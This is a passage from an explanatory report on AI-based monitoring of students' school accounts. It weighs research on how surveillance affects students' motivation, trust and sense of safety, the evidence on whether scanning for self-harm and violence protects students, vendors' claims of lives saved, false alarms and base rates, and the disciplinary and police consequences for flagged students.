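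Students who had been watched played for an average of 2.8 of the next ten minutes, compared with 5.4 minutes for those who had not. A human observer and a camera had almost the same effect. The two groups had built similar numbers of models, so a teacher who looked only at the work would not have noticed the effect. When Rajala sorted the students' ratings of the task into positive and negative, the groups did not differ significantly, so a survey might have missed it too. The difference in playing time is large, but it comes from one master's thesis that measured play during a ten-minute wait.

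Plant and Ryan (1985), in *Intrinsic motivation and the effects of self‐consciousness, self‐awareness, and ego‐involvement*, also found that video surveillance and the presence of a mirror each reduced intrinsic motivation. The mirror result suggests that part of the effect may come from people becoming preoccupied with themselves, even when nobody else is judging them.

In 1993 Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson tested whether the observer's purpose matters. Surveillance reduced people's later interest when they believed the observer was checking up on them or evaluating them, but not when the observer claimed to be just curious. This supports self-determination theory, although attribution theory could also explain it, since a curious observer gives people less reason to work hard. The result suggests that what students believe about the purpose of monitoring may matter as much as what the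 software collects. Software used only to find students in danger may do less damage than the same software used to catch time-wasters, provided students believe what the school tells them.

### What later research adds

Most later research in this field is about rewards, which raise the same question of whether outside pressure weakens inner interest. *Turning "Play" into "Work" and "Work" into "Play"* (Lepper and Henderlong, 2000) describes a long controversy and more than 100 further experiments. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies. Rewarding people simply for doing a task reduced the time they later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, which puts the average rewarded person below about two-thirds of unrewarded people. It reduced how interesting they said the task was by only 0.15 standard deviations.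 As in Rajala's experiment, the loss was larger in people's behaviour than in their own reports.

Lepper and Henderlong also report that expected rewards can undermine interest in an enjoyable task but increase it in a dull one. If surveillance works the same way, it should do more harm to a student's interest in writing a story for pleasure than to their interest in a page of grammar exercises. Schools already grade and supervise most work, so monitoring software may add little pressure on a student who is only working for a mark. These are inferences, because none of the experiments used school monitoring software or lasted more than a few weeks.

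Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Wißler (2020), a University of Bayreuth press release, describes experiments in which 170 people competed at arithmetic. Learning how they compared with their group raised performance by about 20 percent among people who were not monitored, but did not motivate those on camera. A classroom dashboard that combines rankings with surveillance might also fail to motivate students.

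### Is software worse than a human observer?

People seem to feel less free when they think an AI is judging them than when they think a person is. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) tested this with 157 university students, who worked in groups over Zoom to invent ideas for a theme park. A research assistant monitored some groups, while others believed an AI was monitoring them. After three minutes, the observer told them they were not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to think of attractions alone. Students with the AI observer produced an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those with the human observer.

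The "AI" was only a Zoom account that the researchers had created, so the difference came from what students believed and from how the message reached them. The research assistant had spoken to the students, while the AI had sent text. In a second experiment with 117 students, both observers sent text and stayed for the same length of time, and the gap was smaller. Students with the AI observer produced an average of 6.2 ideas, compared with 7.7 for those with the human observer. They also rated their autonomy lower, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.6. But students who felt less autonomous did not produce significantly fewer ideas, so a loss of autonomy may not explain the worse performance. Neither experiment included a group without an observer, so they can't show whether surveillance itself reduced creativity.

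The purpose of monitoring also mattered. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 adults to imagine working in a call centre that analysed their calls. They expected to feel less autonomous with an algorithm than with a human when the aim was to evaluate them, but not when it was to help them improve. This may explain why Raveendhran and Fast (2021) came to the apparently opposite conclusion that people accept tracking more readily when no human is involved. People may dislike being judged by software but prefer it for private feedback, much as the Australian students preferred a hint on the screen to a visit from the teacher.

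### What teenagers tell and what adults find out

Research on families gives some idea of how monitoring might affect trust. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* explains that psychologists have often measured how closely parents monitor a teenager by how much the parents know. But parents can learn things by asking, by setting rules or because the teenager tells them. The Swedish psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr argued in 2000 that parents get most of their knowledge from what teenagers volunteer. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* cites many later studies that support their argument.

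If the same is true at school, monitoring could leave adults aware of fewer students in danger, even if the software detects some they would have missed. Suppose that 100 students a year in a district tell an adult that they or a friend are in danger, and that software detects another ten cases. If monitoring makes 15 of the 100 keep quiet, and the software misses 12 of those cases, the district learns of 98 cases instead of 100. Nobody has measured the real numbers, and monitoring might not stop any students from speaking up.

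Family research suggests that the effect of supervision on teenagers' openness depends on its form. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries, surveying them at ages 13, 15 and 16. It compared parents' questions and rules with psychological control, which means using guilt or withdrawing affection to make a child think and behave as the parent wants. Teenagers who reported more psychological control at 13 felt more overcontrolled at 15 and told their parents less at 16, though the effect was small. Questions and rules had no such effect. When the researchers left out survey items about keeping secrets, teenagers whose parents asked more questions later volunteered more information.

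In other research, summarised in *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, parents' questions did not protect teenagers and could make things worse for those with an adventurous temperament or a poor relationship with their parents. Rules, however, helped to prevent criminal behaviour. Selçuk and colleagues also cite studies by Skyler Hawk and others in which Swedish and Dutch teenagers were more likely to feel that their privacy had been invaded or that their parents controlled them too much if their parents questioned them or set rules. In China, rules were not linked to feelings of invaded privacy, and questions were only modestly linked to them. Teenagers' reactions seem to depend partly on whether they think an adult has the right to ask.

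Some teenagers want more supervision. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?* reports a survey of 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Depending on the topic, 6 to 26 percent thought their parents should monitor them more, and 9 to 24 percent thought they should monitor them less. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks. A policy of leaving teenagers alone could therefore fail some who feel that nobody is paying attention.

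These findings are hard to apply to schools. Scanning a student's account is more like secretly reading a diary than asking how the day went, so the reassuring results about parents' questions may not apply. Students may also resent an impersonal system less than a parent who snoops, and they may blame the district without losing trust in their own teachers. But a parent's questions can show affection, and Selçuk and colleagues found that teenagers later saw their parents as warmer if the parents had asked them more questions. Students are unlikely to see affection in software that scans every account.

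Ray and Boitey (2026) argue in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* that school surveillance damages trust. They write that students report trusting adults less because of it and being less willing to talk about mental health, problems at home or a friend in crisis. This is evidence of what students think surveillance does to them. To show that it changed their trust, researchers would need to question the same students before and after monitoring began.

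### Do cameras make students feel safer?

Cameras are the most studied form of school surveillance in research on perceived safety. According to *Comprehensive approaches to addressing mental health needs and enhancing school security*, about 77 percent of American schools had cameras, but there is little evidence that students share administrators' confidence in them. Some studies it summarises link cameras to more fear of harm, and one links them to more physical victimisation. *Perceived effectiveness and intrusiveness of school security countermeasures* (Byrd, Kapadia and John, 2025) notes that students generally feel safe at school, but extensive security can sometimes make them feel less so.

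Students' reactions to cameras may depend on where the cameras are. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which students at schools with outdoor cameras felt safer, while those at schools with indoor cameras felt less safe, less supported and less fairly treated. One possible reason is that students think outdoor cameras are there to detect intruders but indoor cameras are there to watch them.

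Studies like these can't easily show that cameras cause fear, because violent schools have more reason to install them. Cameras may still frighten students by reminding them of dangers they had not been thinking about. Monitoring software is less visible, so it may frighten them less, but it can't reassure students who don't know it is there.

Cameras reassure some students. In *Safety and Inner City Neighborhood Change*, researchers talked to students at a school in an area under redevelopment, many of whom felt safer inside the school than in the neighbourhood. One primary school student said they felt safe at school because "there is cameras, there is security guards". Students and parents in *School Built Environments and Bullying Behaviour* blamed bullying partly on the lack of cameras on sports fields and in changing areas. A policymaker in the same study suspected that cameras only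 move bullying to places without them. A review of interview research cited by Burke and colleagues found that students often thought cameras only moved risky behaviour elsewhere, too.

Students would benefit if monitoring made them feel safer. *Feeling Unsafe at School and Associated Mental Health Difficulties*, a systematic review, found that an average of 19 percent of students felt unsafe at school, and that feeling unsafe was associated with depressive symptoms and suicidal behaviour. Bullying could cause both the fear and the depression, so making students feel safer would not necessarily make them less depressed. Some groups need reassurance more than others. In a survey that Ray and Boitey cite, 37 percent of Black and 40 percent of Hispanic secondary students agreed that they were safe from violence at school, compared with 53 percent of white students.

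### What students say about school surveillance

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against school surveillance, commissioned a survey of 502 Americans aged 14 to 18 in October 2022. Klein (2023) reports in *Surveillance Tech Is Supposed to Make Students Feel Safer* that about a third said they always feel as if someone is watching them. More than one in ten said that surveillance makes them feel "anxious", "exposed", "paranoid" or "violated", though Klein's wording doesn't make clear whether that figure is for each word or for all four together.

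In the same survey, 27 percent of students were concerned that their school could use the information to discipline them or their friends, and 22 percent that the police might get it. If the laboratory results on the purpose of monitoring apply to schools, these students may be the most likely to feel controlled, whatever reason their school gives.

The ACLU survey asked about surveillance in general, including cameras, so its figures do not isolate the effect of AI or of activity monitoring. It also had no comparison group, and some anxious teenagers would feel watched in a school without any technology. But its sample was nationally representative, so it is better evidence of how common these feelings are than interviews with a few students.

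Burke and colleagues, a group at the University of California San Diego, studied attitudes to software that scans students' public social media posts. In October 2019 they surveyed 529 people online, asking them to rate its benefits, its risks and their overall support:

| Group | Number surveyed | Benefits (3–21) | Risks (3–21) | Support (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults aged 18–22 | 206 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 3.8 |
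| Parents | 205 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Teachers | 77 | 16.9 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| School administrators | 41 | 16.9 | 12.2 | 4.8 |

Young adults saw fewer benefits and more risks than any other group. Their average support was close to the neutral point of 4, but in their written comments most were either strongly for or strongly against monitoring. Supporters in every group mainly hoped that it would prevent violence and bullying. One young adult thought that monitoring social media slightly was a good idea because bullied children "won't hardly talk to anyone".

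Opponents among the young adults predicted anxiety, paranoia and hostility towards schools. One said they would stop using social media. Most of the comments were about what monitoring might do, but one opponent described actual trouble with teachers over something they had not posted, and said it "made me more depressed than before". Average support was lower among respondents who were not heterosexual (4.0) than among others (4.6).

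The young adults were 21 on average, and Burke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey current middle or high school students. The sample was also not nationally representative. The study shows that people who had recently left school disagreed with the adults who run schools, but it does not measure how monitoring affected trust or mental health.

### Can a trusted teacher make monitoring less frightening?

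Some teachers believe that being watched weakens students' motivation, trust and sense of safety. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026), 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany discussed illustrated stories about AI in the classroom. In some stories, the software assigned students' tasks or groups, and in others it showed the teacher which students were struggling. Each story had a good and a bad ending, so that participants would consider both.

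A teacher with 28 years' experience said that whether students fear AI monitoring depends partly on the teacher's personality and on the "fundamental relationship of trust". Another teacher worried that going straight to a student after an alert would look like suspicion, and suggested regularly walking around and talking to everyone. A third thought a student might feel less pressure if he did not know the software would notify the teacher. Hiding the notifications might reduce the pressure until he found out, but students in the study wanted to know what data the software shared and with whom.

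The students' comments partly support the teachers. Students were willing to share learning data with their own teachers, who could use it to help them, but not with parents or classmates. They also trusted teachers more than AI, though many teachers expected the opposite. However, one 16-year-old disliked a teacher and so hardly communicated with them. A teacher's good relationship with most of the class would do little for a student like this, who might be among those the school most needs to hear from.

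Nagashima and colleagues did not test whether trust makes monitoring less frightening. The students and teachers did not know each other, and they were reacting to stories about learning software, not to real monitoring or to software that scans private messages for signs of self-harm. Trust may also be hard to rely on if monitoring weakens it. A student who trusts a teacher could stop doing so after the teacher mentions something the student never told anyone.

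### Stress, confidence and development

Stress has the most evidence of these three possible harms, but nearly all of it comes from what students say. Teenagers told the ACLU that surveillance makes them anxious, and Dutch students reported more test anxiety when someone proctored their exams. The Australian students and most of Burke's respondents were predicting how they would feel. None of these studies took a physical measure of stress, such as heart rate.

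The claim that monitoring damages students' confidence is mostly an inference. A 14-year-old told Nagashima and colleagues that school already meant pressure and being told by teachers what you do badly. Constant automated assessment could plausibly make this worse, but the researchers did not measure confidence, and software that detected progress might improve it.

The claim that monitoring delays development is also an inference. Self-determination theory gives a reason to expect a delay, since young people need chances to make their own decisions, and Danielle Citron reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from the value of privacy. Selçuk and colleagues followed teenagers for three years, but they studied parents and measured what teenagers disclosed, not how mature or independent they became.

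A longitudinal study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show whether students' mental health changes after monitoring begins, but none of these researchers reports one on monitored students. Burke and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the effects on students still needed investigation.

Researchers would now struggle to find many American schools without monitoring for comparison. A district could instead turn off after-hours monitoring in randomly chosen schools for a year, while keeping other ways for students to get urgent help. Researchers would ask students in every school about their mood, their sense of safety and whether they would tell an adult about a problem, before the change and several times after it. Students object most to monitoring outside school hours, so any effect on trust should be easiest to detect by turning off that monitoring.

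## Does scanning for self-harm and violence protect students?

Nobody knows whether scanning students' accounts prevents suicide or violence. School staff describe students they reached in time because of an alert, and some of these reports are convincing. But only one study has compared suicide rates in places with and without a monitoring product, and the difference it found could have other causes.

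### Students no adult had noticed

Many young people at risk tell no adult. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that 35 to 43 percent of young people who have had suicidal thoughts or hurt themselves have never told their parents. Joel Stoddard estimates that professionals' current methods may miss half of the young people at risk (*Joel Stoddard, MD, discusses 5 profiles among youth suicide deaths*, Contemporary Pediatrics).

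Staff who receive alerts say the software finds some of these students. In *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, says the district contacts parents immediately in about half of the cases the counsellor sees, and that families often had no idea anything was wrong. In Highline, a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used the monitoring to ask for help, knowing that a staff member was reading what they wrote.

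Burke, Bettis and colleagues surveyed 217 parents who had recently received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that parents install on a child's phone. About a third first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk, and 72 percent said it had made them closer to their child. These figures are biased in the app's favour, because the researchers left out parents whom the alert hadn't worried at all and did not ask the children. They still suggest that scanning can alert adults to a possible risk they didn't know about.

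### How companies count the lives they save

In the summer of 2016, Gaggle's reviewers began keeping a tally of lives saved, according to *Saving Students' Lives* (Yoegel, 2017), a post on the company's blog. They counted imminent suicide threats that they had found and passed to a school, and the total reached 122 by April 2017. The company claimed to have saved 722 lives in 2018–19. THE Journal's *Online Student Monitoring Platform Prevents Suicides* (2019) describes these as students who were actively planning or attempting suicide. A company press release reprinted by RCN America Illinois (2025) claims 1,088 lives saved in 2024–25 and more than 6,300 over five years.

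Many of these students were probably in serious trouble, but the tally is right only if every one of them would have died without the alert. Gaggle monitors about 6 million students, so if it saved 1,088 lives in a year, at least 18 in every 100,000 of its students would otherwise have died by suicide. The American suicide rate for ages 15 to 19 was 7.3 per 100,000 in 2003, before this kind of monitoring existed, according to *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, by Aseltine and colleagues. The rate has risen since, but Gaggle's 6 million also include young children, who very rarely die by suicide. So the claim is very unlikely to be literally true.

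Most suicide attempts are not fatal. *Introduction to a Special Series on Youth Suicide* (Ayer and Dickstein, 2025) reports that about 10 percent of American high school students say in annual surveys that they have attempted suicide, and 2.5 percent say they needed medical attention for an attempt. Interrupting an attempt therefore does not always prevent a death, but it is very valuable even when the student would have survived.

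GoGuardian, another monitoring company, uses an even looser method. It states in a press release that its Beacon product has prevented physical harm to an estimated 18,623 students since March 2020 (GoGuardian, 2025). According to a footnote, this is the number of students whom Beacon's alerts identified as at risk. The count would therefore include students who were flagged by mistake or were hurt despite the alert.

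### What the Bark study shows about prediction

A company's count can't show whether the students it flags are at greater risk. In *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) looked for warning signs in data from Bark. More than 2,600 American school districts were using the company's free monitoring software. Some of the researchers worked for Bark and others for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency.

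The researchers identified 227 students who had set off a severe alert between July 2019 and May 2020. This meant the software had found a statement pointing to a recent or imminent suicide attempt or self-harm, and human reviewers had confirmed it was about the student who wrote it. They matched each of these students with five others at the same school who had been monitored for as long and sent a similar number of emails. They then compared what the software had flagged earlier for both groups in eight categories, including cyberbullying, violence, depression and profanity.

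Students with severe alerts had more earlier flags in almost every category. About 2 percent of their online activity involved cyberbullying, for example, compared with 1 percent for the other students. The number of different categories mattered most:

| Categories flagged earlier | Odds of a severe alert, compared with students who had none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 2 | 6 times |
| 3 | 15 times |
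| 4 | 34 times |
| 5 or more | 79 times |

The true value of the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 180. The figure is also of limited use for prediction, because odds 79 times higher can still mean a low risk. If one in 10,000 students with no earlier flags went on to have a severe alert, the risk for students with five kinds of warning sign would be about 0.8 percent. More than 99 in 100 of them would never have a severe alert.

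The study by Sumner and colleagues suggests that signs of distress build up before a student writes about suicide, and that a combination of signs is more informative than a single word. It does not show that alerts prevent harm, and the researchers make no causal claims. Every student was monitored, so there was no comparison group without alerts, and the researchers did not examine how schools responded. They had no hospital records, and the outcome they predicted was a Bark alert, so a student who became suicidal without typing anything about it on a school account would not have counted as a case.

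### What RAND found

RAND's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), first released in December 2023, is the main independent study of these products. The researchers reviewed the existing evidence and interviewed dozens of people, including school staff, parents and healthcare providers. They called their work preliminary.

K-12 Dive reports that some staff and healthcare providers described students at imminent risk of suicide whom the software had identified and the school's other programmes would have missed. The researchers concluded that alerts might save lives, especially where mental health staff are scarce. But they wrote in Time that no study had checked whether flagged students were at risk, or measured how many at-risk students the software missed. Nor had anyone documented whether flagged students received care. Interviews can show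 that the software sometimes works, but not how often, or whether it does more good than harm.

RAND recommended that districts ask their communities about monitoring, tell families how it works and how to opt out, and teach students about mental health. It also recommended tracking what happens to students after an alert. This would answer several of the open questions, and districts already have most of the records they would need.

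In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* called the technology promising but said there was still not enough data on how well it identifies students at risk.

### Lower suicide rates in counties with Beacon

A few months later, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared youth suicide rates in 65 American counties where schools had used Beacon for a sustained period with rates in 1,236 counties where they had not. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over time, so that lasting differences between the groups don't distort the result. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for demographics and region.

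This is the best evidence that monitoring saves lives, because the study measured deaths instead of alerts. It is still weak, because districts chose whether to buy Beacon, and those that did may have hired counsellors or started other programmes at the same time. Many schools in the comparison counties probably used another company's monitoring. If so, the study compared Beacon with a mixture of rival products and no monitoring.

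The pandemic is another possible explanation. Sabia and Schaller found that youth suicide rates historically fell during American summer holidays and rose when schools reopened, and that this pattern broke when the pandemic began. If the Beacon counties kept more students at home for longer, that could have lowered their rates.

The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. County figures include young people whose schools did not use Beacon, so if Beacon covered half of a county's young people, it would have to prevent more than half of the suicides among those it covered to lower the county's rate by 26 percent. Alerts could do that only if most students who are about to harm themselves first typed something revealing on a school account and an adult then managed to help.

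The abstract states that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian repeats this caveat on its blog, but its press release lists the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

The press release also cites Neosho, a Missouri district that once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average and reported no suicides in the four years after it adopted Beacon. Neosho also introduced community programmes for students' physical and emotional needs, so nobody can tell how much Beacon contributed. A rate that extreme in a small district would probably have fallen anyway.

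### What district records show

Companies rarely publish their rates of false alarms, so the best figures come from district records that reporters obtained. Bryan and Lurye reported on Vancouver and on Owasso, Oklahoma. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) covered Lawrence, Kansas, and Polk County, Florida. All four districts used Gaggle.

| District | Period | Alerts | Known results |
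|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | No count of false alarms |
| Owasso | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000, including 281 for suicide | District does not measure effectiveness |
| Polk County | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

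Lawrence has the most useful record. More than 200 of its false alarms came from homework. Officials did not dismiss the remaining 400 or so alerts, and they say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But "nonissue" was a judgement by school staff, not a clinical assessment. Staff may have believed a student who hid a real danger from them, or taken seriously an alert about a student who was fine.

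Of the Vancouver documents that set off alerts, over 1,000 concerned suicide and almost 800 concerned possible violence. Many were serious, but others were false alarms, such as an essay about the importance of consent and a short story with a mildly violent scene. Staff there see some value in false alarms, and one counsellor said they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of how much danger students are in. Vancouver flagged about 10 percent of its students in one year. Polk County, with more than 100,000 students, averaged about 125 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 800 students. Students in Vancouver can't be 80 times more troubled. The districts may have used different settings, or Polk's figure may include only the alerts that reached its school safety programme. A district could raise or lower its total just by changing what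 the software looks for.

None of these records shows how many students in danger the software missed.

### How often would a flag be right?

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many students are in crisis. Suppose a district has 10,000 students, with 100 in crisis, and its software flags 80 percent of those 100 and 2 percent of everyone else. That gives 80 correct flags and 198 false alarms, so 29 percent of flags are right. If only 10 students are in crisis, about 4 percent of the same software's flags are right.

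| | 100 students in crisis | 10 students in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 8 |
| Students missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 198 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 4% |
| Share right after human review | 59% | 13% |

The last row shows the results if reviewers discard three-quarters of the false alarms but also mistakenly discard a tenth of the correct flags. With 100 students in crisis, the reviewers spare about 150 students an unnecessary response, but eight more students in crisis go unnoticed.

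Although these error rates are invented, the effect of rarity is real, and it also explains why a high accuracy figure can be misleading. Sumner and colleagues put the accuracy of Bark's severe alerts above 95 percent, but in a district with 10 students in crisis, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.9 percent accurate.

The base rate also depends on what a school is looking for. About one in five American high school students seriously considers suicide in a given year, according to Ayer and Dickstein, so a flag for suicidal thoughts has a fair chance of being right. Students planning to attack their school are far rarer than 10 in 10,000, so if the software had the same error rates, almost all of its flags for planned attacks would be false.

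### When is a mostly wrong alarm worth acting on?

A school can reasonably act on flags that are right only 4 percent of the time if checking them is easy and does little harm to students who are flagged wrongly, because missing a real danger could lead to a death.

Suppose the response is a private half-hour conversation with an adult the student knows, and it prevents serious harm to one in ten of the students who really are in crisis. The school would hold about 250 unnecessary conversations for each student it saved from serious harm if 10 students were in crisis, or about 25 if 100 were. Many parents would think even 250 conversations worthwhile. Hardly anyone would accept 250 night-time police visits for the same result, and frightening encounters could put some students at risk.

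Even a correct flag can harm a student if the response is bad. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary psychiatric examinations as traumatic. A sensible district would talk to the student first and escalate only if the student seemed to be in danger, but it would need to act immediately, even on a weekend, if a message described an attempt in progress.

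This argument considers only the students whom the software flags, but monitoring also affects others, such as those who stop searching for help. The 208 conversations in the rarer case would take about 100 hours, which staff could otherwise spend with students who ask to see them. The argument also assumes that the conversation helps at least some students, which nobody has measured.

### Is there better evidence on violence?

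There is even less evidence that monitoring prevents violence. In The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022), an official in San Marcos, Texas, said that the software had stopped students from harming each other, but that nobody knew how serious the threat had been. Most threats never lead to an attack, so the lack of an attack after an alert is weak evidence that monitoring prevented one.

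The most encouraging result comes from a University of Chicago Crime Lab study in which Chicago school officials monitored students' social media and offered targeted help. Students were less likely to be involved in shootings outside school, had fewer suspensions and attended more often. Burke and Bloss (2020), who describe the study in *Social Media Surveillance in Schools*, still saw no evidence that the commercial products achieve what their sellers claim. The improvements in Chicago may have come from the help rather than the monitoring.

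### A trial that could settle the question

A staggered rollout would be a fair test. Researchers would recruit a few hundred districts that wanted monitoring and randomly choose which would start in the first, second or third year. Every district would eventually get the software, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group. All of them would need the same plan for responding to a student in crisis, or the trial would partly test the plan. Most American schools already monitor students in some way, but only 38 percent of the district technology leaders in CoSN's survey reported using AI for safety monitoring, so there should be enough districts to recruit.

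Suicides are too rare to be the study's main outcome. At the 2003 rate, about 73 of every million teenagers would die by suicide in a year. If monitoring prevented a tenth of those deaths, there would be seven fewer, a drop that could easily happen by chance. Attempts that need medical care are far more common, at around 25,000 per million high school students, so a fall of a tenth would be much easier to detect. The researchers should take these figures from hospitals and anonymous surveys, not from the software's alerts.

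The trial would also need clinicians to interview a sample of students soon after the software scanned their accounts, including many it had not flagged. This would show how many students in danger the software misses. The clinicians would have to help anyone they found to be at risk, which might slightly reduce the difference between the groups.

### What else protects students?

Trials like this are possible, since researchers have already run them on other kinds of prevention. Aseltine and colleagues evaluated Signs of Suicide, an American programme for whole schools. In 2007 they described it as the only such programme to have reduced suicidal behaviour in a randomised study.

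Danuta Wasserman and colleagues published a larger trial in 2015, involving 168 schools in ten European countries. After a year, pupils who had taken part in classroom discussions and role play about mental health reported about half as many new suicide attempts as a comparison group. Training teachers to recognise pupils at risk had no significant effect, and neither did screening pupils with a questionnaire and referring them for help. Like monitoring, those two programmes relied on adults identifying the right pupils, so their results give supporters of monitoring reason for caution. Software might do better if it finds pupils whom teachers and questionnaires miss.

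Laws that require suicide prevention training for school staff have not clearly helped either. *Associations between youth suicide rates and state school personnel suicide prevention training* (Shah-Hartman, Greenawalt and colleagues) found no link between these laws in American states and changes in youth suicide rates.

Crisis lines let young people decide whether to ask for help. The United States launched a national crisis number, 988, in July 2022. From then until the end of 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11 percent fewer than earlier trends predicted, according to *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* (Becker's Behavioral Health). In the ten states where answered calls had increased most, suicides were 18 percent below the predicted number. Other things also changed after the pandemic, so this evidence has some of the Beacon study's weaknesses,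 and most of the people it covers had left school.

Anonymous tip lines rely on reports from friends, and young people tell friends about suicidal thoughts more often than they tell adults. Colorado's tip line received a record number of reports in 2024–25, 11 percent more than the year before, according to Safe2Tell's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2026). Like a company's count of alerts, this count measures how often someone raised a concern, not how often anyone prevented harm.

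However a school learns that a student is in danger, somebody has to help. Education Week's *Spotlight on Creating Safe Heavens* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of American principals in a RAND survey said it was hard to ensure that students with anxiety or depression get appropriate care. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on RAND's study of monitoring, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counsellors. Owasso had used Gaggle for about eight years when a student there died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded to some families' reports of harassment with "deliberate indifference". The district already had those reports, so better detection would not have been enough.

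Research cited by K-12 Dive links shortages of mental health workers to higher youth suicide rates, although places that lack counsellors often lack other things that could affect those rates. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, or roughly $5 per student per year. Employing one more counsellor would have cost about the same, but one person could get to know only a small share of 22,000 students. However, the software flags nearly 2,200 students a year, which gives existing staff about 12 to follow up every school day. A district where students already wait weeks for an appointment would probably gain more from the counsellor. Software makes more sense where staff have time to help but don't know which students need it.

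## What happens to students who are flagged, and who is flagged most?

About half of teachers at American schools with activity monitoring know of a student who got in trouble because of it, and a quarter know of one the police contacted. Other students get help, or never learn that the software flagged them. LGBTQ+ students and students with disabilities report more of the harmful outcomes than their classmates do. Schools monitor some students more than others, but there is little evidence on whether the software also makes more mistakes about them.

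### What a flag can lead to

School staff dismiss many flags. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of theirs. Other flags lead to a talk with a counsellor or to punishment. In CDT's survey on the 2021–22 school year, 54 percent of teachers reported referrals to counselling and 78 percent reported flags for breaking school rules, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms of Student Online Activity* (2022).

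Discipline is common partly because schools use the software to look for more than danger. *Beyond the Classroom* lists "violations" as one of Gaggle's three categories of flag, separate from the one for imminent threats. In *Out of Step* (2025), a CDT report by Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel on the 2023–24 school year, 37 percent of teachers said their school or district uses activity monitoring to catch students cheating with generative AI.

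CDT's surveys give the best national figures on what happens after a flag. Students selected from a list the consequences that "have happened to you or another student at your school", and teachers selected those that had happened to any student at theirs. The list included outing, which CDT defines as sharing a student's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent.

| Consequence of monitoring | Students, 2023–24 | Students, 2024–25 | Teachers, 2023–24 | Teachers, 2024–25 |
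|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble for something a student did online | 45% | 39% | 49% | 51% |
| Trouble for how a student reacted when confronted | 29% | 24% | 29% | 27% |
| Contact from the police | 20% | 18% | 24% | 25% |
| Outing | 12% | – | 7% | – |

The figures for 2023–24 come from the Center for Democracy & Technology's slides for *Out of Step*, and those for 2024–25 from *Hand in Hand*, by Laird and colleagues. Both sets of figures cover only people who said their school monitors students.

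These percentages show how many people know of at least one case, not how many students it happened to. If one student in a school of 1,000 is outed and 120 students hear about it, 12 percent of its students could truthfully say they know of a case. The survey can also miss cases. A student whose parents learn from the school that she is gay may tell nobody, and her teachers may never find out.

Laird and colleagues conclude that the consequences "have largely stabilized or slightly decreased". The fall from 45 to 39 percent among students is probably not due to chance, since each survey questioned around a thousand students at monitored schools, but the teachers' figures barely changed. Laird and colleagues also write that outing has not become more common, although their chart of consequences has no figure for it. The figure for outing had already fallen from 19 percent in 2022–23 to 12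 percent in 2023–24.

Police contact has fallen more clearly over a longer period. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) reported that 44 percent of teachers knew of a student the police had contacted because of monitoring. The figure was 38 percent in 2022–23, then 24 and 25 percent. One likely reason is that fewer schools send alerts to the police after hours. The share of teachers who said someone in public safety receives after-hours alerts fell from 32 percent in 2022–23 to 23 percent in 2023–24. Another 27 percent did not know who receives them.

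A student who broke no rule online can also be punished for how they react to being flagged, even if the flag was a false alarm. For example, a student who learns that an adult has read their diary may swear at the teacher who brings it up and be punished for swearing. About a quarter of students and teachers know of a case in which a student got in trouble for their reaction.

### A joke in an unsent email

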